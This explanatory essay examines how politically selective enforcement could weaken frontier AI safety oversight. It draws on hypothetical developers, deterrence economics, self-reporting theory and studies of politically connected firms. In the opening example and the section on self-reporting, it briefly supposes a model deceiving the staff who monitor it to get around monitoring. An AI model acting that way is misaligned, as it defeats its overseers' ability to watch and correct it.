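# How AI safety oversight degrades when enforcement becomes politically selective

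## Selective enforcement and the oversight of frontier AI

Politically selective enforcement is the use of official discretion to treat firms differently for similar conduct because of their political loyalty or ties. Lawyers and economists have long studied it in other industries. In 2026 it became an issue for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, describes the frontier as a moving benchmark and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American companies with a clear lead. Companies that train and release frontier models are called developers, or labs. There are few of them, and they sell to and lobby the governments that regulate them.

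Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, in a country whose law allows fifteen days to report a serious safety incident. At both companies, a model deceives the staff who monitor it, and both report the incident two months late. Alder's chief executive gives money to the governing party, while Birch's has attacked the government's AI policy on television. The regulator makes a friendly phone call to Alder and fines Birch the maximum amount.

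This may be favouritism, but the facts so far do not settle it. Officials might have fined Birch because it deleted the logs, and let Alder off because it fixed the fault within a day. That would be ordinary enforcement discretion, the freedom every regulator needs to choose whom to inspect, charge, penalise or excuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Attorney General may sue over violations of the state's frontier AI law, with penalties that rise with the severity of the offence. Somebody has to judge that severity and decide which cases deserve a suit. Unequal outcomes become objectionable when the reason for them is something other than conduct.

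Suppose instead that neither company pays anything, because the regulator has too few people to read the reports. This general under-enforcement weakens the rule for every company, whether or not it is politically loyal. The European Union may be heading for this problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the European AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Understaffing doesn't favour any company by itself, but it does widen the regulator's discretion, because an office that can open only two cases a year has to choose which companies to pursue.

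Regulatory capture is different again. An industry captures its regulator when it gains so much influence over the rules, or the people who apply them, that they serve the industry at the public's expense. Under capture, Alder and Birch both benefit, perhaps because they lobbied together to extend the fifteen days to ninety. New York may be an example. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state first passed a requirement that outside auditors check developers, then dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Whether successful lobbying amounts to capture is debatable, but the change benefited every developer under the law, whatever its politics.

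Political selection splits an industry into favored and disfavored firms, whereas capture gives its firms a shared interest. Birch would escape its fine if its chief executive had Alder's opinions and friends and nothing else changed. In practice the categories overlap, since an understaffed regulator can use its few cases against critics, and one well-connected firm can capture an agency and turn it on its rivals. They are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. More inspectors would fix under-enforcement, but a partisan regulator would only use them to inspect Birch more often.

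### Forbearance and retaliation

Alder's phone call is forbearance, which means not enforcing a rule against a firm that has broken it. Birch's fine, if politics explains it, is retaliation, which means official action to punish a firm's speech or political stance, whatever reason officials give. Selective enforcement can involve either one without the other. A government may excuse its friends' violations while enforcing the rules normally against everyone else, or it may enforce the rules against everyone and also penalize its critics on invented grounds.

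Forbearance need not be corrupt or favour the rich. The political scientist Alisha Holland studied it among street vendors and squatters in Latin American cities, where politicians left laws unenforced to win the votes of the poor. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Holland defined forbearance as a revocable decision not to enforce a law. Because politicians can change their minds at any point, she explained, violators remain exposed to their whims. A favoured developer is in the same position. Alder still has a violation on file, and the official who excused it in spring can revive it in autumn, or threaten to, if Alder's chief executive says something the official dislikes.

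Lawyers disagree about how far to trust officials with the power to excuse. Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* (2016) examines laws that let an agency lift statutory requirements. Deacon acknowledges the fear that agencies will use this power to give powerful groups regulatory breaks, but sees no special reason for wariness and argues that forbearance can be a useful tool of government. Much seems to depend on whether an agency announces a waiver, explains it and offers it to any firm in the same position, or excuses Alder in a quiet call.

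Concern about retaliation crosses party lines. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that an AI approval agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would likely punish politically disfavoured companies, and that the risk is especially high for a product people use to create expressive content. This is a prediction by analogy and doesn't prove that such retaliation has happened. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review for any attempt to restrict a model.

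### Comparing like cases

Showing that enforcement was selective requires looking at Alder's file as well as Birch's, because Birch did report late and officials can truthfully say that the fine is lawful on its face. Likewise, leniency towards a donor proves little if the regulator is just as lenient towards its critics.

American courts have turned this reasoning into a legal test. In *United States v. Armstrong et al* (1996), black defendants facing crack cocaine charges alleged that prosecutors had selected them by race, and asked for the government's records. One of the government's objections was that there was no evidence it had failed to prosecute comparable people who were not black. The U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants seeking such records must first produce some evidence of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory intent. In *United States v. Bass* (2002), a death penalty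 case, the Court repeated that evidence of discriminatory effect must include a "credible showing" that prosecutors spared similarly situated people of another race. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Smith* (2000) digests a federal appeals court ruling that defined a "similarly situated" person, in part, as one who engaged in the same type of conduct.

The bar for proving selective prosecution is high, and critics understandably object that it makes many well-founded claims impossible to prove, since prosecutors hold the records of the cases they never brought. Comparing similar cases can still help weigh evidence about AI companies, with political loyalty in place of race. But the absence of a comparable firm does not show that enforcement was even-handed.

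Frontier AI makes the comparison unusually hard. Because there are so few developers, there may be no Alder to compare with Birch. Models differ in what they can do and when they come out, and the company that first releases a model with a dangerous new capability will draw officials' attention first, whatever its politics. A developer's conduct can also be hard to separate from its politics. One that refuses the terms of a government contract on principle has taken a political stance, but it has also become a different kind of supplier.

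A comparison also requires a known standard. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, so only participating companies would know the details. If two developers get different answers under an unpublished standard, outsiders cannot tell whether their models were alike in the respects that mattered. There may still be good reason to keep tests of a model's ability to attack computers secret.

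When the comparison between firms fails, the remaining evidence is weaker. It consists of what officials said, when they acted, and whether they followed their own procedures. This can be strong evidence of intent, but it does not show whether a loyal firm would have been treated any better.

### What the oversight consists of

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI as they stood in June 2026. All nine share four duties for developers: assess a model's dangerous capabilities, take measures against those risks, document this work in a safety framework, and publish at least a redacted version. Officials can enforce these duties in several ways.

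One form of oversight is testing before release, in which government experts check a model for abilities that matter to national security. In the United States, a federal office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements for such tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Published safety policies let others hold a company to its promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they set the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the state's role is to ensure that it follows its own policy and does not make materially false statements about its compliance.

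California gives developers fifteen days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with EU law, has more tiers of deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health or property.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that only Illinois requires independent audits, annually from 2028. California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

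Illinois and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

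Governments can also put pressure on AI developers through powers that were not designed for AI safety, such as procurement and export controls. The US government used both on Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, Tom's Hardware reported, after Anthropic would not relax its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and a June directive barred non-US citizens from using two of its models. These are national security powers, and it is disputed whether politics influenced their use. Such powers are distinctive because officials can aim them at a single company, and because losing government contracts or a foreign market may cost a company far more than a state fine. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of company-specific interventions with few published standards.

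### Why regulators depend on what developers reveal

Most of the instruments above depend on information that the developer supplies, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or observe how staff use one internally without the developer's cooperation. A pollution inspector, by contrast, can sample the river below a factory without asking the owner.

California's law relies heavily on developers to report on themselves. The fifteen-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, and usually only the developer can notice it. For risks from internal use, the state receives summaries of the developer's own assessments, by default every three months. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided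 they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the original for five years. Even the Illinois auditors will check companies against standards that the companies wrote.

Regulators' dependence on AI companies for information is partly deliberate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Legislators have also tried to make it harder for companies to withhold information. California forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. The EU can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes. But officials have to know what to request, and relying on whistleblowers still means relying on sources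 inside the company.

AI developers' safety reporting varies when it is voluntary. California's legislators wrote into their law a finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

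Regulators therefore depend heavily on self-reporting, which means a company telling the regulator about its own violation or incident before the regulator finds it. Birch's own report led to its fine. Had the company kept quiet, officials might never have learned of the incident, and Birch's lawyers will remember that when they next have something to report. Alder's lawyers may conclude that reporting is safe and that a late report, or the lapse behind it, carries little penalty. Whether real companies respond this way, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

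### Three regimes and three outcomes

Federal oversight in the United States is formally voluntary. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for developers to offer the government early access to their models and disclaims any mandatory licence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord he and six companies signed in September "morally binding". Companies cannot, however, decline export controls or procurement decisions. Together, these could produce de facto licensing, in which release needs official assent although no law requires it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the government's go-ahead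 before the wide release of their latest models.

State law is binding in California and will become binding in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the Code of Practice as still voluntary and the Commission as the sole enforcer of the rules on models.

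If political selection damages oversight under any of these regimes, the damage should appear in how many incidents developers report, how soon they report them, and how much of their testing they publish. It should also appear in safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power developers put into making models safer and the delays they accept for that purpose. Disclosure can be a poor guide to investment, because a company that fears officials may work hard on safety but say little about it, and one with friends in office may publish freely while cutting corners.

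The remaining outcome is the credibility of rules, meaning how far firms and the public expect officials to apply a rule as written, whoever is affected. It is the hardest of the three to measure because it consists of expectations, and executives who complain about uncertainty have their own interests. Their complaints are still informative when they contradict an earlier position. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, described AI executives who had funded the push for deregulation but were asking Washington for a formal framework by late June.

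## What theory predicts when penalties depend on loyalty

Suppose Alder, the developer with friends in office, is deciding whether to buy a safety measure, such as a second team to monitor its models for deception. The measure costs $20 million a year and cuts Alder's chance of breaking a safety rule that year from 10% to 4%. Fear of punishment is one reason to buy it, and the economics of law enforcement offers a standard way to estimate how strong that reason is.

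Let *a* be the probability that officials penalise a firm that has broken the rule, *b* the probability that they penalise a firm that hasn't, and *F* the size of the penalty. Without the measure, Alder's expected penalty is (0.10 × a + 0.90 × b) × F. With it, the expected penalty is (0.04 × a + 0.96 × b) × F. Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount the measure saves:

deterrent value = Δh × (a − b) × F

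Here Δh, the fall in the chance of a violation, is six percentage points. The formula gives the firm's marginal deterrence, meaning how much its expected penalty falls when it behaves more safely. It assumes the firm cares only about averages, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million is as bad as losing $1 million for certain.

F is $1 billion in this example, roughly the largest European fine for a company with $33 billion in yearly sales. If F were only an American state's $1 million fine, the measure would save Alder at most $60,000, even if officials caught every violation. In the United States, F therefore has to include the loss of contracts, export permission and months of sales.

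Under even-handed rules, officials penalise 60% of violators and no one else (a = 0.6, b = 0), so the measure saves $36 million and is worth buying. If officials are lenient towards Alder and a falls to 0.2, the measure saves only $12 million. If they penalise Birch, the developer that criticised the government, 60% of the time when it breaks the rule and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the measure again saves $12 million. Neither firm buys it, because at this price it is worth buying only when a − b is greater than a third.

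Alder's expected penalty is $20 million without the measure and $8 million with it, while Birch's is $420 million without it and $408 million with it. Birch's expected penalty is much larger, but buying the measure reduces it by only about 3%.

### Why punishing the innocent can weaken a rule

Leniency weakens deterrence, and b does too, because punishing people who comply reduces the extra cost of breaking the rules. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives a simple example. If courts convict half of all offenders and the fine is $50, a crime costs an offender $25 on average, so only people who would gain more than $25 commit it. If courts also convict one in ten innocent people, staying honest costs $5 on average. The extra cost of the crime is then only $20, so people who would gain between $20 and $25 now commit it too.

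Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, credit this point to the economist I. P. L. Png and state it in general form. If officials wrongly clear a share ε₁ of the guilty people they detect and wrongly penalise a share ε₂ of the innocent ones, deterrence is proportional to 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, so the two kinds of error weaken it equally. The theory concerns honest mistakes, but a wrongful fine changes a firm's calculation in the same way whether the official was careless or vindictive.

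In a later paper, *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (2001), Polinsky and Shavell model officials who take bribes from the guilty and extort money from the innocent by threatening to frame them. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and officials catch 11% of offenders, so an offender pays $1,100 on average. Corrupt officials settle for a bribe of $7,000, and they can threaten innocent people 30% as often as they catch guilty ones. Offending then costs an average of only $539 more than obeying the law. Favouritism lowers the penalty for violators, as bribery does, and retaliation raises it for everyone else, as extortion does, although a donation to the governing party isn't the same as a bribe to an inspector.

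Economists disagree about how much b matters. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about what someone did from mistakes about who did it. If the police misjudge a car's speed, a careful driver may get a ticket, so driving slowly loses some of its value. If they misread a number plate, he may get another driver's ticket whether or not he was speeding himself, so the mistake doesn't change his reason to slow down.

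Political punishment may be more like the misread plate. If officials fine Birch for its chief executive's interviews, on top of any fine for violations, Birch pays the political fine whatever it does about safety. Both a and b rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.6 and the measure is still worth $36 million.

The Birch example above raised b to 0.4 but left a at 0.6, which assumes that hostile officials are more likely to penalize Birch when it is innocent but not when it is guilty. Suppose instead that politics and misconduct are two independent routes to a single penalty, with chances of 40% and 60%. A violator then escapes both 24% of the time, so a is 0.76, the gap is 0.36, and the measure saves $21.6 million, just enough to justify its cost. Retaliation does the most harm to deterrence when it replaces ordinary punishment, as it would if officials meant to bring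 only one case against Birch and cared little whether it was for actual misconduct.

Garoupa and Rizzolli, replying to Lando, point out that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender usually goes free. In their example, the chance of rightful conviction falls from 50% to 40%, and the extra cost of crime is again $20. This could apply to AI if a regulator that can bring only a few cases brings one against Birch instead of Alder. Alder would then lose its incentive to comply, though Birch might keep its own.

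Laboratory evidence also comes from two experiments in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012), in which participants chose whether to steal from each other under different error rates. Failing to punish the guilty and punishing the innocent both weakened deterrence, but punishing the innocent weakened it more. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. A large company with many shareholders may be less risk-averse than a person in a laboratory, so punishing the innocent might not have this extra effect on companies.

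Penalties also influence how serious a violation a firm commits. In Polinsky and Shavell's survey, a polluter that faces a $100 fine for dumping one gallon and a $500 fine for dumping five has a reason to stop at one. Birch's regulator imposed the maximum fine for a late report, so it could not punish Birch more severely for hiding the incident altogether.

### Buying loyalty instead of safety

So far the firm has taken a and b as given. Now let an ordinary developer, facing a = 0.6 and b = 0, spend $5 million on loyalty in the form of donations, well-connected hires and public praise. In return, a falls to 0.2. The developer's expected penalty drops from $60 million to $20 million, a saving of $40 million. These are its options, in millions of dollars:

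| What the firm buys | Spending | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety measure | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 8 | 33 |

Loyalty is the firm's cheapest option, and it also removes the financial reason to buy the safety measure. Without that option, the firm would have bought the measure. Once the firm has allies in office, the measure costs $20 million but saves only $12 million.

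Loyalty is worth even more to a firm that officials dislike. If Birch could move from its present position to Alder's, its expected penalty would fall from $420 million to $20 million, a saving ten times what the ordinary firm gains. Retaliation against one developer can therefore raise the amount that others will spend to avoid the same treatment. The statistical studies of politically connected firms examine whether officials grant leniency in return for such spending, and how much.

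*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) builds a theory of regulation on a similar choice. In its model, a firm can invest in advance in the means to intimidate officials, delay cases or fund an official's political opponents, and it does so whenever this costs less than the fine. Raising fines is therefore a poor remedy. To restore Alder's $36 million incentive, the government would have to triple F to $3 billion. That would also increase what the ordinary firm saves through loyalty from $40 million to $120 million, and expose an innocent Birch to a 40% chance of losing $3 billion.

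Company size matters for the same reason. In Glaeser and Shleifer's account, as American companies grew in the late nineteenth century, so did the harm they caused, but the cost of subverting the law did not. A fine set as a share of worldwide turnover has a similar effect, because the fine grows with the company while the cost of influence may not grow as fast. They conclude that where firms can subvert the law cheaply enough, it may be better to have no rule. The harm happens either way, and the rule only adds the expense of getting round it, such as the $5 million spent on loyalty in the table.

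### Whether to report a violation

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard theory. In their model, a violator that comes forward pays a fixed sum *r*, and officials do not investigate it further. A violator that keeps quiet faces an investigation with probability *p* and, if found out, pays a larger sum *s*. Violators report when *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

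The regulator does best by setting the penalty for self-reported violations (r) equal to, or slightly below, the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty for those who are caught (p × s). Violators then report, and their average penalty stays about the same, so deterrence does not weaken. The regulator saves the money it would have spent investigating them, and violators who dislike risk can accept a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The reasoning also applies to accidents. One example in the paper is a firm that takes precautions against discharging pollution and reports any discharge that occurs, which is much like an AI developer's position.

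In the numbers used here, the expected cost of silence is a × F, or $600 million under even-handed rules. Suppose the regulator charges $500 million for a violation that the firm reports itself. In millions of dollars, a firm that has already broken the rule faces these choices:

| Firm and treatment | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm, even-handed rules | 600 | 500 | Report |
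| Favoured, no loyalty discount for reporters | 200 | 500 | Stay silent |
| Favoured, loyalty discount for reporters | 200 | 150 | Report |
| Disfavoured, officials honour the reporting price | 600 | 500 | Report |
| Disfavoured, officials impose the full penalty on reporters | 600 | 1,000 | Stay silent |

Alder stays silent because its political allies will probably overlook the violation if it comes out. The penalty for reporting was set for other firms, so to Alder it looks worse than the risk of staying silent. At the theoretical optimum, the regulator sets the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, so even slight favouritism would make silence the better choice.

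If Alder's friends also cut the price of reporting to $150 million, Alder reports again. The regulator then learns about every violation, but each one costs Alder $150 million instead of $500 million, so the value of the safety measure falls from $30 million to $9 million. Alder's safety spending would dwindle to almost nothing even though its disclosure would look exemplary.

Whether Birch reports depends on the form the hostility takes. If officials watch it more closely, so that *a* rises to 0.9, silence costs $900 million and Birch has more reason to report, provided that they still honour the $500 million price. If they use its reports against it, Birch keeps quiet. Kaplow and Shavell rule out this second possibility by assuming, in their basic scheme, that a report closes the case. In practice, a report may well lead to a new case, because officials can use it to decide where to look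 and can quote from it.

The chance of wrongful punishment, b, does not affect a guilty firm's choice between reporting and silence, but it can give an innocent firm a reason to confess. With b at 0.4, an innocent Birch expects to lose $400 million. If the reporting price were $300 million and a report ended the matter, Birch would do better to confess to something it had not done. Companies similarly settle cases that they think they could win.

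When officials have little chance of finding violations themselves, as is usual with frontier models, they rely more on firms' reports, and it takes less distrust to stop firms from reporting. Suppose a violation carries a $1,000 million penalty, but only 5% of hidden incidents would ever lead to one. The expected cost of staying silent is then $50 million. Even a complete amnesty for firms that report won't persuade a firm to come forward if it sees more than a 5% chance that officials will use its report to impose the full penalty.

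### Promises that cost nothing to break

A reporting scheme depends on officials keeping their promise of a reduced penalty after they have the report. An official who dislikes Birch then gains by breaking the promise, and loses nothing unless someone punishes him for it. Birch can foresee this. If it believes that officials will charge the agreed $500 million with probability *q* and the full $1,000 million otherwise, reporting beats silence only when *q* is at least 80%.

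Safety spending has a similar problem, because a firm must pay for a safety measure before it knows how officials will treat it. Suppose the measure saves the firm $36 million if enforcement stays even-handed, which has probability q, and $12 million if enforcement becomes selective. The firm buys the measure if q is at least one third. In this example, then, a loss of trust stops disclosure well before it stops investment. Other numbers would give other thresholds, but reporting should generally be more sensitive to a loss of trust, because a report exposes the firm to the whole penalty at once, while a safety measure keeps some of its value even under a biased regulator.

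Promises of leniency are just as easy to withdraw. In a footnote to their corruption paper, Polinsky and Shavell observe that an inspector who takes a bribe from a restaurant can still threaten to report it and demand a second payment. An owner who expected this would not pay the first time. The inspector could reassure the owner by handing over the evidence or by building a reputation for keeping such bargains. Alder has no such assurance while the government keeps its file, so it has to keep showing loyalty. Even so, if loyalty costs Alder $5 million and could save it $40 million, it is worthwhile as long as the favour has better than a one-in-eight chance of holding. A company can therefore stay loyal despite a degree of doubt that would stop it from reporting.

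Officials' concern for their reputation can make a promise of even treatment believable. Officials who want reports next year have some reason to keep this year's promise, and in an industry with so few firms, a broken promise is hard to hide. Reputation is less of a restraint on officials who expect to leave office soon, or who can pass off a broken promise as ordinary enforcement. Courts and published rules help by giving these officials something to lose if they break the promise.

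This is one of the practical arguments for the rule of law, the principle that known, general rules should bind officials and citizens alike. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends old, general-purpose law, such as contract and tort (the law of compensation for harm), against new statutes written for particular technologies, partly because the older law applies to everyone, "politically favored or not". Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted rules to be the same for whole classes and to cover an unknown number of people and cases. Such rules are hard to use against an enemy because the people who write them can't know whom they will affect.

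There is also a moral argument against selective enforcement that doesn't depend on incentives. The state owes the same treatment to two firms that have done the same thing, so selective enforcement would be unjust even if it led Birch to build safer models.

Frontier AI does not fit Hayek's condition well. A law for developers with more than $500 million in revenue covers a handful of companies that any legislator could name, so its general wording protects them less than a traffic law's general wording protects drivers. Without such laws, which Dickinson might oppose for this reason, a government would still have its procurement and export powers, which are easier to use against a particular company than any statute.

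### A model of weak AI regulation

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a safety rule can make AI products less safe. Despite the title, their model does not address whether weak or biased enforcement also backfires.

The model has two firms in a chain. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue in proportions they agree on beforehand. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator moves first and can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both. The penalties are strict, so both firms comply.

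In the simplest version, with every cost and revenue parameter set to one, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If the regulator then requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist cuts its contribution to zero because the specialist must meet the minimum even without help. The specialist contributes exactly 0.49, so the product is slightly less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version some minimum just below the unregulated level always has this effect, however the firms share the revenue, as long as neither takes it all. A minimum at or above the unregulated level never has it.

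Regulating both firms can leave everyone better off. If the generalist must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms could not sustain this bargain without a regulator, because the specialist would cheat once the generalist had done its part. The rule works as a commitment device, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

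"Weak" here means a low minimum standard for downstream firms, which the regulator enforces perfectly. The model leaves out politics, and Alder and Birch are rivals rather than supplier and customer, so the theorem does not show that selective enforcement makes AI less safe. It might apply if officials exempted a favoured generalist but held its business customers to a low standard, since that would recreate the conditions under which regulation backfires in the model.

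The commitment result is more useful here because it shows what happens when a firm can escape a rule that binds its partner. In the case with two minimums, suppose the specialist can ignore its own because it has friends in office. The generalist still delivers 0.50, but the specialist now stops at 0.75, where its own profit is highest. Safety is better than it would be without any rule, but the generalist's payoff falls to about 0.13, less than it earned with no regulation. A firm that expects this has good reason to oppose a rule it would have welcomed if it bound both firms.

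### Why a firm might invest in safety anyway

The opening example assumed that Birch's chance of wrongful punishment, b, stays at 40% however careful it is. That may be wrong, because officials who want to punish a critic usually need a pretext, and a firm with a spotless record gives them fewer. With so much at stake, even a slight drop in b would make the $20 million measure worth buying. If the measure also lowered b from 0.40 to 0.39, it would save Birch $21.6 million in all.

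The theory supports this prediction well. Polinsky and Shavell cite Craswell and Calfee (1986) on firms that take excessive precautions for fear of a wrongful finding. According to Lando, wrongful punishment lowers deterrence if a firm can only choose between complying and not complying. If the firm can vary its level of care, it will often take more than the law requires, to be safe. It gives up only when the outcome has little to do with its conduct, and Lando reports that earlier scholars considered this unlikely.

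They were considering ordinary legal uncertainty, however, not a regulator with a grudge. The outcome for Birch depends on whether officials need a *plausible* pretext or will settle for any pretext. If a court is likely to examine their reasons, taking care protects Birch, and selective enforcement may increase its safety spending. Birch might also protect itself in less useful ways, by buying measures that impress officials more than they reduce risk, or by writing fewer things down. Or it might give up the activity, since the risk of wrongful punishment works like a tax on it.

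None of this helps with Alder, which has no pretext to deny. But if a violation injures people who can sue, Alder's political friends may not be able to protect it from them. In the opening example, Alder would buy the safety measure if damages averaged at least $133 million per violation, on top of the penalty it expects from officials.

The threat of damages may not deter a company, because a late incident report may have no victim who could sue, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The owner may be able to pay a $1 million fine for using the tank but not $10 million after a spill, so the fine can deter the owner even when liability for the spill would not.

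Courts are open to influence too. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that liability is easier to subvert than regulation, because it threatens a firm with rare but enormous payments, which the firm has strong reason to fight. They cite the United States around 1900, where large companies bribed judges and wore down opponents. By the estimates they cite, families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to this line of work, holds that courts and regulators are both vulnerable to bias and subversion, and that neither is better in every case. Courts do have an advantage when enforcement is selective, because private victims can sue without an official's permission.

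Customers may also reward safety, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, where firms invest in it even without regulation. But customers can do this only if they can tell which products are safe, and biased penalties make that harder. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* makes the same point about criminal records, which are weaker evidence of a person's character when courts often convict the innocent.

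In the opening example, every firm penalised under even-handed rules has broken the rule. If Birch has a 10% chance of a violation, a penalty against it is deserved only one time in seven, so a sensible customer would largely ignore it. Alder's clean record is also weaker evidence of compliance. Among unpenalised firms without the safety measure, about 4% have broken the rule under even-handed enforcement, compared with about 8% if they have Alder's protection.

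## Statistical studies of politically connected firms

In the worked example, friends in office cut Alder's chance of a penalty from 60% to 20%, and Alder stopped paying for safety. Researchers have looked for both steps in other industries, asking whether regulators go easier on companies with political ties and whether those companies then do more harm. Both questions are hard to answer because companies don't acquire political ties at random. A dangerous business has more to gain from protection, and a large one can afford more of it, so differences between companies with and without ties may come from their size or the danger of their work rather than from the ties.

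### Worker deaths at Chinese companies

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, counted workplace deaths between 2008 and 2013 at 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in hazardous industries, such as coal mining, chemicals, smelting and construction. A company counted as connected if its chairman, its chief executive or one of their deputies had once been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held at least that rank in provincial or central government. The rank matters because a more junior official might not outrank the local safety authorities.

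The data came mostly from company reports and government accident records, and covered 1,332 deaths over 1,475 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). Politically connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees each year, and the others had 0.024.

Connected companies were also larger, and the state owned more of them. Fisman and Wang therefore adjusted for size, state ownership, industry, province and year. They then compared each company with itself, using the years in which a connected executive arrived or left, and the gap hardly changed. A connection was associated with about 0.05 extra deaths a year per 1,000 employees, or one more death every two years at a company of 10,000 people. In the full sample, that makes the death rate at connected companies roughly three times the rate at unconnected ones. Among companies whose status changed during the study,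 the rate was a little over twice as high with a connection, because their unconnected rate was higher to begin with.

Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major ones. They looked at companies that had a politically connected executive in some years but not others. Among years in which nobody died, newspapers reported a major violation in 4.6% of those without a connected executive and in none of those with one. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% either way. The gap in years without a death rests on a handful of reports, and chance alone would produce one as large about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence that connections kept inspectors away until somebody died but not afterward. The pattern is firmer for pollution fines, which regulators imposed on these same companies in 17% of their unconnected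 years and 7% of their connected ones.

Investors also behaved as if a fatal accident ended the protection. In the 30 trading days after one, connected companies' shares fell by over 8% relative to those of unconnected companies, whose shares barely moved. Connected companies had been more profitable, but this advantage disappeared in the year after a death. Many also lost their connected executives after a fatal accident, though in 19 of these 26 cases the executive moved to another senior corporate job.

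Fisman and Wang are cautious about claiming that connections cause deaths, because former politicians were not randomly assigned to companies. The accidents surprised investors, which suggests that companies were not hiring former politicians because they expected accidents. Profits also rose, which would be unlikely if the former politicians were just bad managers. The true gap in deaths is probably wider than the reported one, because well-connected companies can hide deaths more easily. Accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal, were more than three times as common at connected companies.

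State ownership does not explain the result either. Jia and Nie studied that separate channel, collusion between local governments and state-owned coal mines, at about the same time. A contrary view is that former politicians care more about workers than businesspeople do. Fisman and Wang cite work by Dong, Luo and Wei on employee benefits at private Chinese companies as evidence for it. Both could be true, since a company run by a former politician could offer generous benefits and still neglect workplace safety.

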